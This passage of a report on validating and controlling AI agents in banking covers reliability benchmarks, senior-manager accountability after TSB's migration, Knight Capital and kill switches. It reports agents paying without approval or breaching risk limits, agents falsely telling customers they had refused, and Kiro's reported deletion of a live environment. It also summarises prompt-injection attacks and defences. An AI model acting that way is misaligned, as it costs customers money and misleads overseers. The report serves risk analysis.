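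| Model | Single assignments: attempts passed | Single assignments: tasks passed all eight times | With a manager: attempts passed | With a manager: tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

In 173 of the 574 single-assignment attempts in which the agent made the correct main decision, it didn't complete the required actions. Other failures would be hard for a bank to notice. When asked to divide $40,000 among three business partners, Gemini in all eight attempts and Grok in seven paid out the full amount but in the wrong shares, so a reconciliation that compared only the totals would have missed the error. They apparently left an unpaid $275 debt out of the calculation, and one partner received $165 too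 much.

### The arithmetic of repeated steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one such task in five therefore contains an error. By the same arithmetic, a score of 51.3% on tasks of 9.5 calls corresponds to about 93% reliability per call.

Errors are only approximately independent. If an agent opens the wrong supplier's record in step 2, most of the later steps will be wrong too, whereas an agent that opens the right record may complete the rest easily. Some errors also recur whenever the same kind of case comes up, because the model has misunderstood a rule.

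Checks and retries can greatly improve the result. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps, and the agent retries those steps with the same 99% chance of success. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 1% × (10% + 90% × 1%) ≈ 0.11%, and the chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises to about 98%. If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance of completing all 20 correctly is about 90%. Both results assume that the second attempt doesn't repeat the first mistake and that a retry is harmless, which it isn't if a payment timed out but went through.

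τ-bench introduced pass^k to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. For example, an agent might pass a task in six of eight attempts. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight attempts, and both are successes in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. For *c* successes in *n* attempts, the formula is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Researchers then average the result over all tasks.

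A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of *at least one* success in *k* attempts. It suits work where someone can pick the best of several drafts, but it is misleading for payments. On the 25 Bank-World tasks with a manager, Grok passed 22 at least once in eight attempts, for a pass@8 of 88%, but it passed no task all eight times, so its pass^8 is zero.

Pass^k also distinguishes agents with similar averages. On single assignments, Opus passed 42.0% of attempts and Gemini 38.5%, but Opus passed six of the 25 tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini did not do so on any task. If Opus had had the same 42% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts at a given task only about 0.1% of the time. Its successes were concentrated in certain tasks, so a bank could give the agent those tasks and leave the rest to staff. But eight successes in a row are still weak evidence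 of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 69% of the time would manage that about once in 20 tries.

### Right result, wrong process

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores outcome and process separately on 120 customer service tasks, 20 of them in banking, because a good result can come from a bad process. In the paper's example, two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised transaction, but only one tells the customer that the bank requires written confirmation and where to send it, a disclosure that US rules make mandatory in that case.

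Across seven models, 132 of 140 banking runs (94.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 8 (5.7%) also followed the required process. A single missed requirement failed a run, and a language model judged many of the requirements. In a check on 120 runs from all the industries in the study, a human expert agreed with 95% of the failures this judge reported, so judging errors probably explain little of the gap. However, the researchers had used the same runs to develop the judge, and the expert was a software engineer.

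Bank-World measures obedience more directly. On nine of its tasks, the agent needed approval for an exact payment. Agents broke this rule in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they made the payment. In 31 cases they had no approval yet, in five they paid too much, and in five they paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. Grok broke the rule in none of its 67 attempts, although it had the lowest completion rate on single assignments. The simulated bank let the 41 payments go through. An approval gate that releases only the exact transaction a person has approved would have stopped them all, whichever model the bank used.

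The software around the model affects compliance too. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes a simulated retail bank with 19 tools and 156 cases. The bank's rules paraphrase EU law on subjects such as consumer credit and payments. Huyut tested four open-weight models, which a bank can host on its own computers, in five versions of the surrounding software. One model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the policy, and 93.6% when the policy was in its instructions and a second copy of the model reviewed each action. This moved it from last place among the four models to first.

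Across all four models, the reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, without making the agents refuse more legitimate requests. Agents handled the 14-day period for withdrawing from a loan correctly 66.7% of the time, with or without the reviewer. Huyut thinks the reviewer made the same date errors as the agent. Ordinary code can count the days reliably, so a bank should use it for that calculation instead of the model.

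In 26% of the violations, the agent also told the customer that it had not taken the action. Typically it cancelled a loan after the deadline, then replied that the deadline had passed and it couldn't cancel. Someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of these denials. Even so, a bank that samples its agent's conversations to check quality should compare them with the log of tool calls.

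Agents also break rules when nobody asks them to. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in areas such as portfolio management, credit advice and wage setting. The models violated a legal, honesty, fairness or privacy constraint in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. One group of cases limited how much of a risky asset the agent could hold. No model complied when the user asked outright for a breach of the limit, but two went over it more than 90% of the time when the user only set a target for returns. A test that checks only whether an agent refuses bad requests would have cleared both. In longer runs of 30 periods, some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as their targets rose.

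### How often does manipulation work?

An attacker can manipulate an agent through a document it reads or by talking to it directly. In *FinVault*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten models with written prompts that, for example, tried to override the agent's instructions or impersonated someone in authority. The agents worked in 31 simulated financial workflows, with databases they could change. An attack counted as successful only if it triggered one of 107 built-in weaknesses, such as a way around an authorisation check. Of the 856 attacks, 6.7% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50% against Qwen3-Max. In the payment workflows, success rates ranged from 6.2% to 41.1%.

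Those averages understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. Yang and colleagues tried eight techniques on each weakness. Against Haiku, the model with the lowest average, at least one technique worked on 26% of the weaknesses. That figure is more relevant than the average to a bank that lets the same person start again after a failed attempt.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests how well agents resist dishonest callers. It reuses τ-Banking's documents, gives the agent 17 tools, and presents 107 cases in which a simulated caller tries to take over an account, launder money or make a false claim. The agent has to avoid the harmful action and any leak of customer data, and usually has to recognise the fraud as well. Four agents, given one attempt at each case, succeeded in 49% to 65% of them. Some requests are dangerous only because of what the caller said earlier. For example,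 a transfer between a customer's own accounts looks routine unless the customer has already admitted that the money belongs to someone else.

Results on payment authorisation were better in *APort Vault* (2026), which replayed 2,809 attacks against 14 models at its middle levels of difficulty. Only 10 single-message attacks and 73 longer ones produced a forbidden transfer on any model, and none worked on more than five models. Changing models would therefore probably protect a bank from a known attack, but it would give no general protection against new ones. The agent's instructions mattered more. At the level where the prompt told the model to comply, 386 of 853 longer attacks succeeded on at least one model.

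A newer model is not necessarily more resistant either. *INFUSE* (2026), a general test of prompt injection, found that attacks compromised the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs, compared with 26.3% for GPT-5 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5 Nano. The average across models was between 15% and 20%, depending on the scoring method. The tests in this section use different attacks, so a bank can't rank models by comparing rates across them.

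### Separating instructions from data

Defences against prompt injection try to stop the model from following instructions in the material it retrieves. The simplest, often called spotlighting, puts markers around everything a tool returns and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Another repeats the user's request after each tool result. A third runs a separate detector over each result and stops the agent if it finds an injection.

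*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how many of AgentDojo's banking tasks GPT-4o still completed during an attack.

| Defence | Banking tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Spotlighting | 82% |
| Repeating the user's request | 81% |
| Detector | 34% |

Spotlighting and repetition did not reduce the number of completed tasks, but they still depend on the model to follow the right instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that repetition would work against an attacker who knew about it. The detector prevented the agent from completing more than half of the tasks. Some of that loss is deliberate, because every run contained an attack and a bank may well want the agent to stop. But Debenedetti and colleagues found that their detector also raised too many false alarms when there was no attack. The test was also flawed, because in some cases the injected text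 replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, making the task impossible.

Restricting the agent's tools gives firmer protection. In AgentDojo's version, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted and can't add more later, so an agent that only has to summarise a statement can't send money. This defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5% across AgentDojo's four settings. It fails when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools for the task are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the tests. An agent paying a bill, for example, needs the payment tool, which an attack could also use.

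A stricter design divides the work between models. A planning model sees only the user's request and decides the steps. Isolated models read the untrusted documents and return values, such as an amount or a date. The planner uses these values without reading the documents. A hidden instruction in a document can't add a new step to the plan, but it can still falsify a value. If an isolated model takes an account number from a forged invoice, the planner will pay the wrong account. The bank therefore still needs a payment tool that accepts only payees the bank has already approved.

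Models that resist attacks without any added defence can also complete fewer tasks when attacked. In *INFUSE*, attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without an injection to 52.6% with one. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a bank's payments.

### What can validators conclude from a score?

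The simulated people in these tests are fairly reliable but easier to deal with than real ones. Shi and colleagues had annotators review 194 conversations and found serious errors by the simulated customer in only four. They acknowledge that real customers vary more in expertise and often express themselves unclearly. In Bank-World, an agent guessed how a customer wanted some money divided, and the simulated manager told it to leave the payment as it was without asking the customer. Pai and Xian checked their fraud cases with a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, as the caller. A practised fraudster would probably do better, so the 49% to 65% may be optimistic.

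The task sets are also small. τ-Banking has 97 tasks, so a score of 51.3% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the three leaders are effectively tied. Public tasks can leak into the agents being tested. In December 2025, Princeton removed one agent's results from its leaderboard for *TAU-bench Airline*, an older τ-bench test, because the agent's worked examples included test questions. Rupawalla keeps his tasks private to prevent this, but a bank can't run them on its own agent without his cooperation.

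Even a large test can hide the errors that matter most, because a pass rate counts every failure equally. Suppose one agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 payments and loses £50 on each, while another makes a single error in 1,000 that loses £500,000. The second agent scores higher, 99.9% against 98%, but loses 500 times as much. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends that validators report the worst failures and the results for each category alongside the average. A bank can also oversample its largest and least reversible payments, since a random sample would contain very few of them.

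A score also goes out of date when the vendor updates the model or the bank changes the software around it, so Payzun and colleagues want banks to rerun known failures and high-risk cases after either change. Huyut's results suggest that a public score may not apply to a bank's agent even at launch, because the test used someone else's software.

Public tests are therefore better grounds for rejecting or restricting an agent than for approving it. If a model pays before approval in a simulated bank, a real bank has good reason to enforce approval outside the model. Even if the model passes, the bank still has to test its own agent, with its own tools and limits, on cases from its own records. It should run each case several times, plant attacks in some of them, and use the log of actions to score completion, compliance and resistance separately. The results can then support a narrow claim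 of the kind *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes, for example that this version of the agent can correct addresses on payments up to £25,000. Adding another task or raising the limit would require new tests.

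## TSB's failed migration: holding a named manager responsible

Someone at the bank has to decide whether an agent's test results are good enough to put it to work. In the UK, regulators can fine that person for deciding carelessly, even if the fault was in a supplier's software. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 over the bank's failed migration. The case is a good guide to what a manager has to do before trusting a system another company built, although it did not involve AI.

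### A weekend that lasted until December

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. In December 2015, after the Spanish bank Sabadell had taken it over, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform, which Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca describes what followed.

TSB planned the migration for November 2017, then postponed it and adopted a new plan with 15 principles for limiting risk. By January 2018 the bank's risk function was warning that migrating in April would depart from three of them. TSB went ahead over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data transferred correctly, but online, mobile and telephone banking and the branch systems began to fail almost at once. TSB had no practical way to return to the Lloyds platform.

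The failure affected 1.9 million of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank took until 10 December to fix all the problems. Fraudsters exploited the confusion, and TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Morgan Lewis' *UK financial regulators levy nearly 50 million in fines* (2022).

In December 2022 the PRA fined TSB £18.9 million, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, fined it £29.75 million. Both regulators reduced their fines by 30% because TSB settled. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) cites breaches by TSB of two of the regulator's most general rules, which require a bank to act with due skill, care and diligence and to organise and control its affairs responsibly.

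### The letter Abarca relied on

SABIS depended on 85 other companies for the new platform and considered four of them critical. On 5 April 2018, in reply to a request for "comfort" about the platform, SABIS wrote to Abarca that a few tests remained but that it did not expect them to raise any concern. Three of the four critical suppliers had told SABIS they were ready, and the fourth did so on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

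Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims. SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. That day he assured the board in one paragraph that SABIS would be ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memo recommending the migration was 972 pages long, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

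In the months before, TSB had moved a few services early, including its mobile app, cash machines and instant payments, and all of them had problems. The PRA also criticised Abarca for not making sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS in response. He had run SABIS's Spanish arm before joining TSB, but the PRA's outsourcing rules require a bank to supervise even a supplier in its own group.

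The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then took off 30% because he settled. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* notes that this was the first penalty for breaking the conduct rules for senior managers.

TSB had three lines of defence, more than 40 consultants' reports and signed statements from every executive. The statements were identical except for Abarca's paragraph on SABIS. A bank could collect just as much material about an AI agent and still not have anyone check the vendor's most important claim.

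### What counts as a reasonable step?

Abarca was held responsible under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to UK banks since March 2016. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to establish which executives were responsible for their banks' failures. Regulators must now approve anyone who takes a senior management role. Each manager has a statement of responsibilities describing what they are in charge of, and the bank keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. The bank itself certifies each year that less senior staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

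Abarca's statement covered information technology and the design and management of the migration. He had also taken on TSB's duties under the outsourcing rules that concerned SABIS, and another manager held the rest. The PRA therefore had little difficulty showing that SABIS was his responsibility.

A regulator can act against a senior manager under the statutory duty of responsibility. The regulator has to prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job to prevent the breach. It can instead use the conduct rules, as the PRA did with Abarca. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

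Neither route has a complete checklist. The regulator considers what a competent person in the same job would have done, given what the manager knew or should have known at the time. This leaves managers some latitude. The PRA faulted Abarca because his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses", not because a better choice existed. Managers may delegate or outsource work, but they must still supervise it.

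### An agent that sends wrong payments

Suppose a bank lets its payment-repair agent release corrections of up to £1,000 without approval. One Friday the vendor replaces the language model behind the agent. Over the weekend the agent sends 400 payments, averaging £600 and totalling £240,000, to the wrong suppliers.

To hold a manager liable for the wrong payments under the duty of responsibility, the regulator would first have to show that the bank broke a rule, for instance by failing to control the agent properly. It would then have to identify the manager whose responsibilities covered the breach. Whether that manager is liable would depend on what they had done.

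If the vendor had emailed that the new version was at least as good as the old one, and the manager had passed this on to the risk committee without checking, the case would look a lot like Abarca's. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA sees this kind of dependence as a risk across the industry. TSB at least belonged to the same group as its supplier, while most banks have much less influence over an AI developer.

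A more careful manager might have rerun the bank's own tests before accepting the new version, and capped the agent's releases at £50,000 a day. The new version might still have passed, because the tests happened to leave out the type of payment it gets wrong. But if staff had seen complaints on Saturday and suspended the agent that afternoon, the bank would have lost at most £50,000. This manager would have a good defence, even though the model made the same kind of mistake.

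The defence would be weaker if a pilot the month before had misdirected three payments and nobody had found out why. Abarca had a similar warning from problems with TSB's early services.

### Which manager answers for the agent?

At least four senior managers could have some responsibility for the agent. The table uses invented details to show the evidence each would need. The records should date from before the loss, because an explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what the manager knew.

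| Manager | Approved scope | Tests | Limits | Monitoring | Action on warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of payments (business line) | Signed decision on which payments the agent may release | Results on the bank's own failed payments | Reasons for the £1,000 limit | Weekly errors and losses | Date and reason for each reduction in scope |
| Chief operations officer | Procedure for passing cases to staff | Rehearsal of manual repairs | Number of cases staff can review properly | Returned payments and complaints | Time of the order to suspend |
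| Chief information officer | Model version, tools and logins | Results after each vendor update | Proof that the payment system rejects larger amounts | Tool-call logs and alerts | Faults raised with the vendor, and its replies |
| Chief risk officer | Written challenge to the proposal | Independent retest | Total loss the board accepted | Separate sample of payments | Warnings to the board, and what it decided |

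The head of payments should usually answer for the decision to deploy an agent, because that manager benefits from it and knows what a wrong payment costs. But the PRA pursued TSB's technology chief, because the bank had made him responsible for both the supplier and the migration. The duties a bank assigns in its statements of responsibilities therefore matter more than job titles.

If the statements are vague, the head of payments may think the technology department is responsible for the agent, while the chief information officer thinks the business is. As with the inventory entry, a bank should name one manager for each agent and record what the other managers have to provide. The chief risk officer is a poor choice, because someone who runs an agent can't challenge it independently.

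Even this leaves a gap when two agents are safe separately but unsafe together, like the earlier pair that redirected a supplier's payment. If a different manager is responsible for each agent, both managers may have taken reasonable steps without anyone checking how the agents work together. The chief operations officer could take responsibility for that check if their role covers both agents. Otherwise, the responsibility falls to the chief executive.

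### Has the promised guidance appeared?

The FCA told Reuters in December 2025 that it would apply the senior managers regime to agents. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* for not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm.

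The Treasury, the Bank of England (of which the PRA is part) and the FCA replied in April. Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* that all three rejected the Committee's charge of taking a "wait and see" approach and argued that existing rules already cover AI. The PRA had made AI one of its supervisory priorities for the year, so banks could expect questions about it. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

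In June the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that accountability "must remain clear" as AI systems begin to make transactions, and promised a publication on good and poor practice (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). According to Freshfields (2026), the Mills Review of AI in retail finance concluded in July that agents would put increasing pressure on the senior managers regime.

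The FCA published its examples on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on its supervision of firms and on the tests they run with it. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) lists governance and accountability among its three main subjects and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. The FCA met the Committee's deadline, but it is less clear that it answered the Committee's question. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings did little to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

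Six days after Rundle's criticism appeared, the FCA set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulated firm and its senior managers are still responsible for meeting the rules. This helps a regulator respond to a manager who blames the vendor. But a manager deciding whether 3,000 tests are enough also needs to know how much assurance is reasonable, which is harder to learn from examples.

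The government and regulators are reforming the regime to reduce its burden on firms. The first final rules came out on 22 April, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. Lighter paperwork would be welcome, as long as banks keep the statements precise enough to show who is responsible for an agent.

### Australia, Hong Kong and the United States

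Australia's Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2024, is the closest to the UK's. Banks register their accountable executives, who must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches. Regulators can disqualify an executive, and the bank must be able to cut the executive's deferred bonus. If an AI agent sent wrong payments, the main questions would be much the same as in the UK.

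Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required brokers and fund managers to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including risk management and information technology. The requirement identifies the manager in advance, but existing law determines whether that person is liable.

The US has no equivalent regime for banks, though its regulators can still punish individuals, sometimes more severely than in the UK. In 2020 Wells Fargo's former chief executive John Stumpf settled with the OCC over the bank's sales practices, paying $17.5 million and accepting a ban from banking. But without statements of responsibilities, investigators have to use emails and organisation charts to work out who was in charge. That could take years for an agent whose model, tools and permissions came from different departments.

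### Can a manager answer for what nobody can predict?

Nobody can know in advance every step an agent will take, so fining a manager for its mistakes may look like punishing bad luck. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, makes a related complaint that regulators' expectations for human oversight are unclear and may be "fundamentally at odds" with the purpose of agents. Fear of a personal fine may also lead executives to reject useful agents, or to protect themselves with approval steps that staff click through without reading.

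A manager answers for the decision to deploy the agent and for supervising it, not for each action it takes. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* points out that the regime has always allowed for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology. The TSB case supports this view of responsibility. The outages came mainly from faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA fined Abarca over poor supervision and an assurance based on thin evidence, and did not argue that he should have foreseen any particular fault. He could have avoided both failings without reading any code.

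A manager can also estimate how often an agent will make a wrong payment without knowing which payments will be wrong. The 3,000 clean tests in the sample inventory entry suggested an error rate below 0.1%. At 2,000 payments a day, that is an average of at most two wrong payments a day, or £2,000 if no payment can exceed £1,000. The estimate may fail if a criminal manipulates the agent or the vendor changes the model, but a daily cap of £50,000 in the payment system would still limit the loss. If the manager can't limit the loss in this way, the agent shouldn't be allowed to make payments. If it is deployed anyway, the claim that nobody could have predicted a loss may be grounds for criticising that decision rather than a defence of it.

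This reply is convincing for payments, because a bank can cap the money at risk. It is less convincing for an agent that talks to customers, because slightly wrong guidance to 50,000 people can cause a lot of harm without breaching any transaction limit, and the manager may not find out for months.

The objection also has some force on the question of how much evidence is enough. After a loss, any missing test looks like an obvious omission, and a regulator might decide that a manager who had 3,000 tests should have asked for 30,000. Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined the standard the PRA had applied. Until regulators say more about the assurance they expect, a manager's best protection is to record the reasons for each permission when granting it, and to start with limits low enough that the bank could absorb the loss from a mistake.

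## Knight Capital and Amazon's Kiro: stopping, recovering from and reporting a failure

A low limit protects a bank only if software enforces it. The US stockbroker Knight Capital set a $2 million limit on one of its internal accounts, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program built up billions of dollars of unwanted share positions in 45 minutes, and Knight lost about $460 million.

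### One server out of eight

Knight's order router took in customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight gave the router new code for a service that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that the new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers, and meant to delete it during the update. A technician updated seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check.

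Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and didn't retest Power Peg. When orders with the switch on reached the eighth server, Power Peg didn't stop, and it made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't block orders.

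Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technologists tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The SEC said Knight lacked a simple control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. The firm knew how to build automatic stops, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when losses passed a limit. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system without checking whether others could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case (SEC, 2013).

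### What does an automatic limit change?

The loss from a runaway program is roughly the rate at which it loses money multiplied by the time people take to detect and stop it. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes of trading, or about $10.2 million a minute. Stopping ten minutes sooner would have saved around $100 million.

An automatic limit can stop orders without waiting for a person to react. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of $2.5 million a second. A control that blocked new orders once those positions reached $2 million would have acted within about a second. If Knight had then lost the same 7% on them, the error would have cost it around $140,000, plus any losses on orders already at the exchanges.

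The same arithmetic works for the payment-repair agent that may release small payments without approval. Suppose it sends ten wrong payments a minute, averaging £600 each, so the bank loses £6,000 a minute. The last column applies if the payment system blocks the agent once it has released £50,000 in a day.

| Time to detect | Time to stop | Loss with no cap | Loss with a £50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
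| 40 minutes | 5 minutes | £270,000 | £50,000 |
| 40 minutes | 1 minute | £246,000 | £50,000 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | £90,000 | £50,000 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | £36,000 | £36,000 |

The agent reaches the cap after eight minutes and 20 seconds. Without a cap, detecting the problem faster helps far more than stopping the agent faster, because detection takes most of the time.

The cap must count payments when the agent releases them. Knight's position limits did not count orders that were still outstanding, and a payment cap with the same flaw would let an agent send 100 payments of £600 before the first confirmation came back. A daily cap also does not stop a slow error. One wrong payment of £600 an hour would cost £100,800 in a week without ever reaching the £50,000 daily cap, so the bank still needs reconciliation and someone to read complaints.

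### Kiro and the deleted environment

One action can be enough to take down a service, so a cap on a running total would not have helped Amazon in December 2025. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had let its coding agent, Kiro, work on a live system. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a Financial Times report that the agent decided to "delete and re-create the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention".

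Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that the incident affected only a service customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false.

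The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. The access settings allowed Kiro to delete the environment and, if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to do so. An engineer with the same access could have done the same damage but would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which supports its own account. For a bank, the lesson is to deny an agent permission to delete, or to require approval for deletions, however small the task looks.

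There is less public evidence about failures of banks' own agents. In *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking*, Graham (2026) looked for an enforcement action or published supervisory finding against a bank over an autonomous agent and found none up to August. He works for a company that sells software for running agents. His result is little evidence of how often agents fail, because banks usually report incidents to their supervisors in private. The largest related penalty he found was $45 million, for a case in which a modeller at the investment firm Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to 14 live trading models. Like Amazon's incident, that case involved a failure to control who could change a running system.

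### What a stop control must do

A kill switch is a control that shuts a system down at once. Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window doesn't count, because it works only if the model obeys. Ending the agent's program isn't enough either, because payments it has already queued may still go out. For the payment-repair agent, a complete shutdown has five parts.

1. The payment system blocks everything from the agent's login. This comes first because it works even if the agent's own software is out of control.
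2. The bank revokes the agent's credentials and refuses it new ones. Some tools accept a token until it expires, so they need a block as well. The same goes for any agent to which this one has passed work.
3. The bank holds queued payments, scheduled payments and automatic retries. It shouldn't delete them, because many will be correct and due that day.
4. Software copies the agent's instructions, tool calls, memory and version numbers before anyone restarts it. The sample inventory entry had the agent's memory wiped after each case, so the stop has to suspend the wiping too.
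5. Staff receive a list of open cases, sorted into those the agent had not started, had half finished, had sent, or had left in an unknown state. They must check the unknown ones with the payment network before sending anything again.

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will similarly require high-risk systems to have a stop button that halts them "in a safe state". Graham points out that killing a process mid-transaction would not meet that standard. In banking, the high-risk category mainly covers credit scoring of individuals, so the repair agent probably falls outside it. The idea of a safe state is still just as useful for payments.

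The bank also has to decide who may use the switch. If a clerk who spots the problem needs 20 minutes to find a manager, the delay costs £120,000 at the rate in the example. A mistaken stop makes some payments late. The clerk should therefore be allowed to stop the agent, but only someone more senior should be able to restart it.

Many banks don't seem to be ready for this. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) takes its figure from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software. Banks also can't switch off agents they don't know about. A survey across industries found that 82% of organisations had discovered such agents, though Graham, who cites it, warns about its commercial backing.

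In June 2026 the Bank of England's deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked, in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Her question was about financial stability, and a market-wide switch would not stop one bank's agent from paying the wrong suppliers. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic", which makes a bank's own stop control more important. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

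### Why a bank can't roll back a payment

A database can undo a group of changes that it has not yet made final, and an administrator can restore an older copy if something goes wrong later. Both methods work because one organisation controls all the data, but a payment changes the records of at least two banks. Once the receiving bank has credited the money, the sender can't reverse that entry, and the recipient may already have spent it.

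Restoring the sending bank's own database would make matters worse. Suppose the agent sends 400 wrong payments among 20,000 correct ones, and the bank restores the previous evening's backup. Its ledger no longer shows any of the 20,400 payments, although all the money has left the bank. The software may then treat the correct payments as unsent and send them again.

Instead, the bank has to keep the original entries, ask the receiving banks to return the money, pay the right suppliers, and record each step as a new transaction. The receiving bank usually doesn't have to return an instant payment sent by mistake unless the recipient agrees. A court case to recover the money can take years, as Citibank's did against Revlon's lenders.

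A bank can go back to an older version of the agent, but doing so is risky. Knight's technologists increased the firm's loss by removing new code, because the dangerous code was the older code underneath. An earlier version of a repair agent might likewise misread a tool that the bank has since changed. It is safer to stop the payments first, then find the cause, and then test the old version before it runs on live systems.

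### Where does the loss belong?

Banks sort operational losses into seven types set by the Basel Committee, the international group of banking supervisors. None of the types is specific to AI, so banks classify a loss involving AI by what happened.

| Event | Likely Basel type |
|---|---|
| The agent misreads a record and pays the wrong supplier | Execution, delivery and process management |
| A criminal's email redirects a payment | External fraud |
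| An employee uses the agent to pay themselves | Internal fraud |
| The model supplier has an outage and repairs stop | Business disruption and system failures |
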